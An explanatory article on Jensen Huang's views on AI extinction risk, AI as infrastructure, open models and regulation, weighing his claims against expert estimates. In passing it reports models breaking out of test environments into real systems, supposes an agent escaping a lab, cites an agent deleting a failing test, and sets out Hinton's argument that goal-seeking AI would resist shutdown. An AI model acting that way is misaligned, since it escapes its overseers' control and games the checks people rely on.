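# Jensen Huang's public views on AI risk, jobs and regulation

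## Who is Jensen Huang, and why do his views on AI matter?

Jensen Huang, born in Taiwan in 1963, is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to run artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 he became the industry's best-known opponent of the view that AI could cause a catastrophe or put much of the workforce out of a job. He holds that warnings of human extinction have no scientific basis and that ordinary engineering can keep AI systems under control. Several people who build the most advanced AI systems, partly on Nvidia's chips, think he is badly wrong.

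The disagreement matters more because of Huang's business interests and his access to President Trump. Nvidia sells to nearly every company in the dispute, and its revenue rises when they build faster. Huang also said in an interview with Boak (2026), *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, that Trump calls him in the middle of the night to talk about jobs and national security.

### From video games to AI

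In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang wrote that his parents sent him to the United States when he was nine. He learned English at a middle school in Kentucky and washed dishes at a Denny's while in high school in Oregon. His biographer Stephen Witt, who wrote *The Thinking Machine*, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Kentucky boarding school turned out to be a reform school for delinquents, and that Huang's first roommate was a seventeen-year-old with a recent stab wound. Huang later studied electrical engineering, took a job designing microchips in 1983, and founded Nvidia ten years later with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, two engineers from Sun Microsystems.

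They wanted to make a chip that could draw three-dimensional scenes for video games. The first one flopped, and Nvidia nearly went out of business twice. Drawing a moving scene takes a huge number of small calculations, and Nvidia's chips, known as graphics processing units (GPUs), do them simultaneously. According to Witt, a conventional Intel processor uses about 3% of its silicon in each clock cycle, while an Nvidia chip uses 30 or 40%, but programmers find such chips much harder to work with.

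In the early 2000s, physicists and medical-imaging researchers began hacking games software to use these circuits. Huang responded with a free software platform for them called CUDA. He spent more than a billion dollars a year on research while the share price stood still and activist investors demanded change. Computer vision was far down Nvidia's list of possible uses for CUDA, and neural networks were then an unpopular technique within that field. A neural network, the technique from which today's AI developed, is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained one called AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards, which cost about $1,000 together, and it identified images far more accurately than earlier programs.

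Witt argues that Nvidia was not merely lucky, because Huang was deliberately trying to open up some new branch of science. But Huang did not know which one. The episode is good evidence that he will back an unfashionable idea for years at great expense, and weaker evidence that he can foresee what AI will do.

### Why the labs depend on Nvidia

The companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of chips, often for months, and then needs more chips to run the finished model for its users. People in the field call the computing power for both jobs "compute" and commonly measure it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't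 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use from companies like these.

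On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Net income roughly doubled, from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion. Data centres, the warehouses of chips where AI companies train and run their models, brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The games business that Huang started with is now part of the remaining 7%. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's regulatory filing, splits the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing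 chips to China.

Customers stay partly because of CUDA. Witt describes it as deliberate vendor lock-in, since researchers who had learned to work on Nvidia's chips had to keep buying its expensive upgrades or rewrite their code. AI research then developed around those chips. Huang describes the industry as a "five-layer cake" in which chips sit just above energy. Nvidia has also invested in several of the labs that rely on its chips.

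Google is the large exception. It held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to TPUs, chips that Google designs for itself. Anthropic also rents Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. If Nvidia cut its supplies, Google would carry on, and every other lab would still have the chips already in place. The podcast episode *One man could slow down AI. He won't. Why?* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in calling Huang "arguably the one person who could slow down the AI race", though no other supplier could hold back so many labs at once.

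### The people and the terms

Much of the argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction at each step. An agent might book a trip, or find and fix a bug in a program. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, by acceptable means. An agent that deletes a failing test when a programmer asked it to make the test pass is a small failure of alignment. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction. Huang uses the word "doomer", a dismissive term for someone who warns of this risk.

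Huang repeatedly argues with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and his September 2026 blog post on the dangers of AI gave a probability for the destruction of civilisation, according to *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on Huang's reply. Altman runs OpenAI, which set off the present boom when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Hinton, whose Toronto group built AlexNet on Nvidia's cards, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

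### How far to trust the record

Huang speaks in public often, but the records of what he says vary in usefulness. Long interviews are the most useful, because the interviewer can ask him to explain himself and a transcript keeps his qualifications. At conferences he speaks to audiences full of customers and admirers, and his hosts seldom press him. Reporters at press events print only the sentence or two that make a story. Lawyers usually review company statements and written testimony before release, so these are better evidence of what Nvidia will commit to than of what Huang privately thinks.

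Huang gave an interview to CBS News in September 2026. The summary line of Fortune's coverage, Hong (2026), *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, said he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. It left out the date he was talking about. Hong quoted him at more length two weeks later in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026): "2030 is not going to be the end of the world." The zero came in his next sentence and referred to that year. Huang has also dismissed extinction without giving a date, so the summary is consistent with his other statements, but readers can't tell from it what odds he would give for 2050.

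Coverage of the same interview left out other qualifications. The CBS News headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, omits the rest of his sentence, "but not faster than we should". He also said that the people who predict doom must have "ulterior reasons", then added that he did not know what their motives were.

Transcripts of Huang's remarks can be inaccurate. Justin Hendrix, who published the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), warns that software generated it and that readers should check the video before relying on a passage. The EconTalk transcript misspells Huang's name as "Wang". Chinese coverage of his speeches translates his English, so it is a guide to his arguments but not to his exact words.

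Huang's stories may be untrue even when they are transcribed accurately. Witt, who interviewed him many times, likes his anecdotes but warns that their details "tend to shift around a bit over time". For instance, Huang says the market for 3D games chips was worth nothing when he entered it, but Witt counts 30 or 40 companies already competing for it. The same caution applies when Huang recites other people's failed predictions from memory, as he often does.

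### From 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 Huang was mainly enthusiastic about AI. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI, and in March he told the company's developer conference that AI had reached its "iPhone moment". By 2025 he was arguing about AI's effect on jobs. In May of that year, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. A few weeks later, in Paris, Huang told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

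Human extinction became a prominent topic in Huang's public remarks in the summer of 2026. In his June interview with Boak, he was still talking mostly about energy, factories and the need for some government safety standards. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In August he said, more mildly, that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasts that remark with his CBS interview a few weeks later.

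In September, Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology and investment conference, to call the AI scare a hoax. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Huang said at Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco, that predictions of doom "are hurtful". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026), published a day later, quoted him calling such fears "not grounded on science". Yet on 28 September Nvidia released software for keeping AI agents within the authority their operators give them, and Huang said in the announcement that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety". By mid-October he was touring Europe, where he described AI as "completely in our control". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he also said there that society should not tolerate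 security incidents caused by AI and that doomers ought to stop working on the technology.

At the end of October the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had worked for a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia (Steele 2026, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*). US officials reportedly believed that she was a Chinese spy, and Nvidia's board opened an inquiry (Martin 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November. Eleven days later it announced that its directors had voted unanimously to bring him back, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, and that their inquiry would continue.

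House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and two days later he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He told the senators he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written statement, he denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he had not believed her to be a spy. He also wrote that he wants American policy to get the world's AI infrastructure running on American technology, give Americans first access to the best chips, and leave room for open models, which outside developers can download and modify. The statement did not mention extinction. Trump has since encouraged Congress to keep investigating and hinted that he might withdraw his support if damaging new information emerges (Wright 2026, *Jensen Huang Is Becoming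 a Problem for Trump's Hands-Off AI Agenda*).

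## What does he mean by calling AI infrastructure?

Huang thinks most people picture AI as a chatbot, and that this misleads them about what their governments should do. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, an essay he published on Nvidia's blog in March 2026, he calls AI "essential infrastructure, like electricity and the internet". He means that AI is a heavy industry, with power stations, factories and building sites behind it, and that every company and country will come to depend on it. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at a data centre. His opinions on regulation, China and open models rest mostly on the second, which is a forecast.

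### The five layers

Huang was using the cake analogy by December 2025, when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the transcript as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* takes its title from his remarks at the Davos forum in January 2026.

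Energy is the bottom layer. An AI system uses electricity as it produces each answer, so in his essay, Huang treats energy as the limit on how much AI the world can have. Chips, the next layer up, turn that electricity into computation. Above them is infrastructure, which Huang uses here in a narrower sense to mean land, power lines, cooling, construction, networking, and the systems that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine.

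Models are the fourth layer. Huang complains that public debate stops at this layer and considers only one kind of model. He told CSIS that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are four of about 1.5 million AI models, many of which deal with proteins, chemicals or the movements of robots. That count includes hobbyists' variants, each counted the same as Gemini. The top layer is applications, such as drug-discovery platforms, legal assistants and self-driving cars. In September 2026 Huang told Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast, that applications are the most important layer and the one he cares about most, according to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. Its Chinese text of the interview relies on AI-assisted translation.

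Huang believes that all five layers must succeed together. "Every successful application pulls on every layer beneath it," he writes, so a shortage in one layer holds back the rest. Two years ago the shortage was in chips. By October 2026, when he appeared on the investment podcast BG2, companies had announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of chips in the coming year but had land, power and buildings for only 35 to 40. In June he rated the United States as world class in chips, infrastructure and models but weak in energy and applications. That rating also supports his argument about China.

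Futurum Group's *Five Layers of the AI Cake* (2026) adopts the whole scheme as a guide for policy. The firm, which sells analysis of the technology industry, thinks a debate about chatbots and office jobs misses most of what governments need to decide, because each layer has its own economics, bottlenecks and security problems. That seems right, but the scheme covers suppliers and leaves out the people AI affects. If an AI agent escapes from a lab's test and breaks into another company's servers, that company is harmed even if it bought nothing from any layer.

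### From stored answers to AI factories

Huang calls a large AI data centre an "AI factory". He explained why in a conversation with the CNBC presenter Becky Quick in May, transcribed in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). When someone taps on a news video, the phone fetches a stored recording. When someone asks an AI system to plan a wedding, the system has to compute a new answer for that person's circumstances. It produces the answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The new data centre therefore takes in electricity and produces tokens, whereas the old one is a warehouse.

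He overstates the contrast. Spreadsheets have always calculated on demand, and Nvidia's own gaming chips have drawn each frame as needed since the 1990s. But the economics do differ. Sending a stored article to its millionth reader costs almost nothing, while the millionth AI answer needs about as much computation as the first, so costs rise with use, as they do for a power company.

This is why Huang expects to sell so many more chips. He told Quick that an agent needs about 1,000 times as much computation as a system that only generates a reply, and that 100 times as many people now want to use one. He suggested to Klein that the shift from retrieving to generating could eventually multiply the world's computation a billionfold. These are conversational estimates, not measurements, and efficiency improvements could greatly reduce them.

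### What a one-gigawatt site costs and earns

Data-centre companies measure the size of a site by the power it draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to 董, Huang told Klein that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year.

The building cost matches the $50 to 60 billion he gave in March in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Land, power and the building shell made up $15 to 17 billion of that. The remaining 70% or so was for computing, networking and storage equipment, much of which Nvidia sells.

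The rent is harder to believe, because it would repay the whole cost of a site in little more than a year, before running costs. Electricity would take only a small share of it. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $80 each. If Huang is even half right, AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power.

Estimates from others in the industry suggest that this rent can't last across the whole buildout. Brad Gerstner, the investor who interviewed Huang on BG2, estimated that the frontier labs and some similar companies would take in about $200 billion in 2026, and would need $400 billion in 2027 and $800 billion in 2028 to justify the industry's spending. Huang answered that the labs make up only 25 to 30% of demand. He said about a third comes from scientific and conventional computing, which would grow by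 30 to 40% a year even if no AI lab existed, and another third from thousands of start-ups and newer cloud companies.

Suppose 35 gigawatts of new sites open in 2027 and each gigawatt rents for $40 billion a year, the low end of both ranges. Tenants would owe $1.4 trillion a year. The labs would owe a quarter of that, $350 billion, which is nearly all the revenue Gerstner wants them to have, and they would still owe rent on the sites they use today. This estimate is rough, since the new sites would open over the course of the year and companies such as Google use many of their own sites and pay no rent. Still, it suggests that $40 billion is a price tenants pay only during a shortage. Huang partly concedes this. He told Klein that supply will overtake demand at some point, though not in the next two or three years, and that a period of digestion will follow.

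Nvidia also helps pay for some of the tenants' growth. It has invested in CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, which buy its chips and rent them out. When Quick mentioned that people had called these deals circular, Huang replied that for every dollar Nvidia put in, the company receiving it had to raise nine more elsewhere. That answers the charge that Nvidia is simply buying its own chips, but it doesn't show that the other investors would have come without Nvidia. Huang himself said that Nvidia's money gave them confidence.

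### Why he cares more about use than invention

Huang draws a lesson about national power from the comparison with electricity. "Whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution," he told CSIS. He says Britain invented electricity, but the United States grew rich by using it faster and more widely. He repeated the story in a June interview with the Associated Press, using General Electric and its household appliances as the example (transcript in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for 'new social norms'*, 2026).

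Huang's history is loose. Michael Faraday built the first electric generator in London, but Americans such as Thomas Edison invented much of the industry that followed. The lesson Huang draws has better support. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries have overtaken their rivals more by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than by inventing them. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around it. David's finding supports Huang on the importance of applications but counts against his haste, because reorganising work was the slow part and more power stations would not have sped it up much.

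The argument works best for ordinary economic growth and is weaker where a short lead matters. In May, Quick raised the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the Trump administration wanted only a small group to have it for the time being. She had also asked whether AI was a weapon. Huang said no, because everyone in the room needed AI but "none of you should have a nuke". That shows AI has ordinary uses, but not that every AI system is safe to hand out. In the same interview, he said countries should agree not to deploy AI against each other, as they have with chemical and nuclear weapons.

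Huang thinks the use of AI decides who wins, so he treats public fear of it as a danger in itself. He told Quick that his greatest concern was that "science fiction stories" would leave Americans too frightened to use AI. This partly explains why he responds so heatedly to warnings about catastrophic risk, which he thinks do harm even if they never lead to a law.

### Open models

Huang argues that if AI is infrastructure, companies and countries will want to control their own. An open model lets them do so because they can adjust its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with their own data and run it on machines they choose. He accepts that closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT are excellent and says the world needs both kinds. At the All-In Summit he compared closed models to bottled water and open ones to free water, according to 虎嗅's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则*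 (2026). He told Klein that closed models had produced about 70% of tokens at the start of 2026 and open ones about 20%, and that by September open models had 70%. If those figures are right, buyers are already choosing as he predicted, though counting tokens favours cheap models because people use them freely for small jobs.

Washington began debating limits on open models in July, after a release by the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Huang defended open models as vital to the industry (*Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter supporting them. According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

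Huang argues that open models improve security because defenders can run more of them than attackers can. He told the Milken Institute that defenders can't be sure of having a better model than an attacker, but they can be sure of having more models, because there are far more companies than attackers and open models are cheap. He compares these models to white blood cells that swarm to detect a break-in and stop it. But one criminal can also use a thousand copies of a cheap model to try to break into a thousand systems, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Huang has a good case that defenders need open models, but he hasn't shown that they would gain more from them than attackers would.

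Open models are also good for Nvidia. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few giant customers who could design their own chips and cut its profits. Huang says much the same in his essay, where he welcomes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 because it increased demand for chips and energy. In 2026 Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for about $12 billion. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong about who should control a company's AI. Lambert, who wants the same outcome, called Huang's resignation in November a major setback.

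### Crosswalks, seat belts and the law

Huang's favourite comparison for the public is the car. He told the Associated Press that people once said cars killed children, and that this happened because children played in the street. Society then changed its habits, with sidewalks, crosswalks and a rule against jaywalking. In the longer quotation in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans’ Way Of Life Is About To Change Forever, Nvidia CEO Warns*, he adds "regulations, safer cars, seat belts" and says society has to deal with all of it at the same time. Short reports of the interview make him sound as if he is only asking everyone to get used to AI.

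The history of the car supports that longer version. Deaths per mile on American roads fell by about three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, before the federal government set any safety standards for cars, so better roads and habits clearly did a lot. Congress then passed a national vehicle safety law, regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and states later required people to wear them. The death rate has since fallen by about three-quarters again. Habits didn't simply change by themselves, either. The historian Peter Norton has documented how car clubs and manufacturers campaigned in the 1920s to make pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way, so "society adapted" can mean that pedestrians gave up the street to drivers.

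Regulators also supervise Huang's other examples closely. American states set the prices that monopoly electricity companies may charge and typically allow shareholders a return of around 10% a year, far less than a site that pays for itself in fourteen months would earn. Speaking to Quick, Huang compared AI safety with aeroplane safety, then said that engineers can't foresee every malfunction and have to test products in the marketplace. Aircraft makers can't do that with a new airliner until a regulator has certified the design. Of his examples, only the internet, which Congress mostly left alone in the 1990s, is a precedent for light rules. Huang does accept some rules. He told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability, and he backed outside safety auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

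Some critics take the word "infrastructure" further than Huang does. Huang claims that AI is the best chance of turning climate change around. He admits that it will increase the use of fossil fuels for a while, which he compares to the pain of surgery, but he expects AI companies' money to pay for nuclear, solar and storage in the longer run. Noah Gordon replies in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) that technology may not change political relations fast enough to avert disaster, and that AI could only turn climate change around under public control.

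The money is real, but Huang's argument includes nothing that would make data centres buy clean power when gas is quicker to connect, and Trump, whose energy policy he praises, scorns wind and solar. So Gordon has found a real gap. A carbon tax or a clean-power requirement could fill it without public ownership, which Huang doubts would achieve much. When Boak asked him in June about the government taking shares in AI companies, he said Americans already benefit through taxes, jobs and their own investments.

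The car comparison is weakest on timing. The federal safety law came in 1966, nearly sixty years after the Model T, and about 50,000 people died on American roads that year alone. The country could learn from those deaths because each crash killed a few people and everyone else could still change the rules. People who warn of catastrophic risk doubt that anyone could do that after the worst AI accident.

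## Why does he say there is no chance that AI ends humanity?

Huang answers that doubt by saying an accident nobody recovers from will never happen. He has said so in several forms since 2025, and in September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030, a figure that made headlines. His reasons vary a good deal in quality, and one of them isn't about whether AI is dangerous.

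### How his answer hardened

The subject of AI's dangers annoyed Huang well before he became known for his views on it. In *The Thinking Machine* (2025), Witt describes him losing his temper when pressed about them. In December 2025 Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a doomsday was "never going to happen", according to TweakTown's *'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*. He also predicted that AI would generate 90% of the world's knowledge within a few years. Yet TechSpot reported that he gave no direct answer about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, and that he said nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives. It is hard to see how he can be sure that AI won't destroy humanity if nobody really knows its effects.

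Huang was more careful in January 2026, when he said on the technology podcast No Priors that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. But he complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by telling end-of-the-world stories, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. Later that month Amodei published a 38-page essay of the kind Huang had in mind. In it he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

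By May Huang was calling a 20% risk "ridiculous" (Index.vn, *Jensen Huang criticizes doomsday AI predictions by industry leaders*). The same month he accused some chief executives of having a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). In his July interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he said "complete nonsense" twice, once about the end of humanity and once about the loss of half of American jobs. He often combines these two forecasts, although one could easily come true without the other.

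### The warning about 2030

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). That summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon's posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

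His most widely shared sentence was "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and he added "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two people still at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

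Huang replied within days. According to 龙, he said at the All-In Summit that the probabilities lab researchers give for extinction were made up. He objected especially to frightening predictions from well-educated people with the title of researcher, because he thought their credentials made the predictions more frightening. Accounts differ on how far he agreed with what Trump said in a phone call during the event. Dina wrote that he did not adopt the word "hoax", while 龙 reported him saying after the call that Trump could see through the hoax and that this took courage. The CBS News interview followed on 18 September, and *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* (Shilov, 2026) presented it as a dismissal of Anthropic's warnings.

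### By 2030, or ever?

Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, not that it would. Huang's claim that there is zero chance of AI ending humanity contradicts this, but his claim that 2030 is not going to be the end of the world does not.

Huang's claim about 2030 contradicts the other people who warn of extinction much less, because most of them give longer periods. If Hubinger's 10% over ten years were spread evenly, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. But few people would spread it evenly, because they expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, which puts most of the risk later. Someone could agree with Huang about 2030 to within a fraction of a percentage point and still think that AI is the most dangerous technology in the world. Shilov used the subheading "What about by 2031?" to point out the time limit in Huang's claim.

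Huang's remarks to Rogan and Axios suggest he means that AI will never end humanity, but his reasons mostly concern the present. According to TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer*, he has said that nobody currently has any reasonable ability to create a "god AI", a single system with power over everything, and that he wouldn't want one to exist. That is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from such a system next year, but little reason to expect none in 2045.

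Huang also agreed at the All-In Summit that AI had already reached general intelligence, then explained that he judges it one field at a time. He said a self-driving car doesn't have to make him an omelette, and that if it has a tenth as many accidents as human drivers, it is superintelligent at driving. Machines like that may well be safe however good they get. But Coxon and Hubinger are worried about a general system that could do the research to improve itself, which both OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build.

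### Where Hinton's number comes from

Klein asked Huang in their interview about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of disaster. Scribner described the disaster as "societal collapse" and Dina as societal destruction, while Hinton has often spoken of human extinction within about thirty years. A society can collapse and leave most of its people alive, so anyone disputing the figure should first establish which outcome it refers to, but Huang didn't ask. He said the number was not grounded in science or research, and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He said he would tell Hinton that it was irresponsible to say such things.

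Hinton does have an argument. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people, perhaps within twenty years. He argues that a system with goals, whatever they are, will find it useful to gain control and to stop people from switching it off. He also knows of very few cases where something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, and his usual example is a baby and its mother. He says this reasoning alone would lead him to put the risk above 50%, but he gives a lower figure because other researchers whose judgement he respects think the danger is much smaller.

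So Hinton's 10 to 20% is his own judgement, adjusted towards his colleagues'. He told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner noted, because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk, but he is wrong if he thinks Hinton made the number up without reasons.

### What other experts estimate

Hinton is well inside the range of expert opinion. In 2023 he, Altman, Amodei and several hundred others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between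 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, the median estimate is well above zero, and most of the respondents weren't in the business of selling AI safety.

Professional forecasters' views are closer to Huang's. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues had AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events) argue with one another for months. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other. The superforecasters' estimate is the best evidence Huang could cite for a low number, though he hasn't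 cited it.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty governments, gives no overall probability. The February 2026 edition judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, but that they were improving in relevant areas. It said that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is. Its view of present systems is closer to Huang's than to Coxon's, but it does not support Huang's claim that there is no chance. The report was finished before the summer's break-outs, which were brief and which the companies reported themselves.

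### The case against any number

Some critics think all of these figures are worthless, and their argument is better than Huang's. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from decades of records on millions of houses, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and the laws of motion. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases and no tested theory from which to derive a probability. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check for events this rare, because a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for an entire career without anyone finding out.

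Grace and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such estimates. They asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another group how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, although the second outcome is part of the first and so can't be more likely. If a change of wording can double the answer and produce a logical inconsistency, the second digit of any such estimate is meaningless and the first may not mean much.

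Axios said much the same about the Anthropic warnings, calling them "impossible to validate or appraise" but arguing that members of Congress needed to hear them. Refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, and a number at least lets other people see what the speaker believes. In 1961 American military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose the phrase meant odds of about three to one against, but Kennedy's advisers took it as encouragement.

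If nobody can know the probability, Huang can't know that it is zero. Dina distinguished the claim that the predictions aren't grounded in science, which is about evidence, from the claim that the chance is 0%, which is about probability. Huang moved from the first to the second as if they were the same. The lack of a good estimate is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities rather than exactly zero.

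### What zero commits him to

There is an old rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. Write H for the claim that AI will end humanity and E for some new piece of evidence. Then:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the probability before the evidence came in. If it is zero, the top line is zero whatever the other numbers are, and so is the answer. So no evidence could change the mind of someone who really believed the probability was zero.

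Someone who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of a laboratory and keeps running for a month while its makers try to stop it, and that this is 100 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The odds become 100 to 999, or about 9%. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first raises them to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%, while the person who started at zero is still at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish church to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The rule also applies to anyone who is 100% sure of doom.

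Huang was giving a television interview, and the fairest reading is that by zero he meant too small to worry about, as people often do. But a chance that rounds to zero, as the superforecasters' 0.38% does, can still be worth worrying about. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths. That figure is an average, since the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. Cars, Huang's favourite comparison, kill that many people worldwide in between six and seven years.

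Huang could object that anyone can justify anything by multiplying a tiny invented probability by a huge number of deaths. That objection is fair against an invented risk of one in a trillion, but weaker against 0.1%, which is lower than most of the experts' figures above.

Huang describes AI safety as engineering, but he has published no calculation showing that the risk of extinction is negligible. Neither has anyone else, because nobody understands how AI might end humanity well enough to put a limit on the risk. Engineers do sometimes show that a frightening risk is negligible. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air and burn the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, and found that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction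 could supply it. Similarly, American regulators want airliner makers to provide evidence that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight, though they don't require the risk to be zero.

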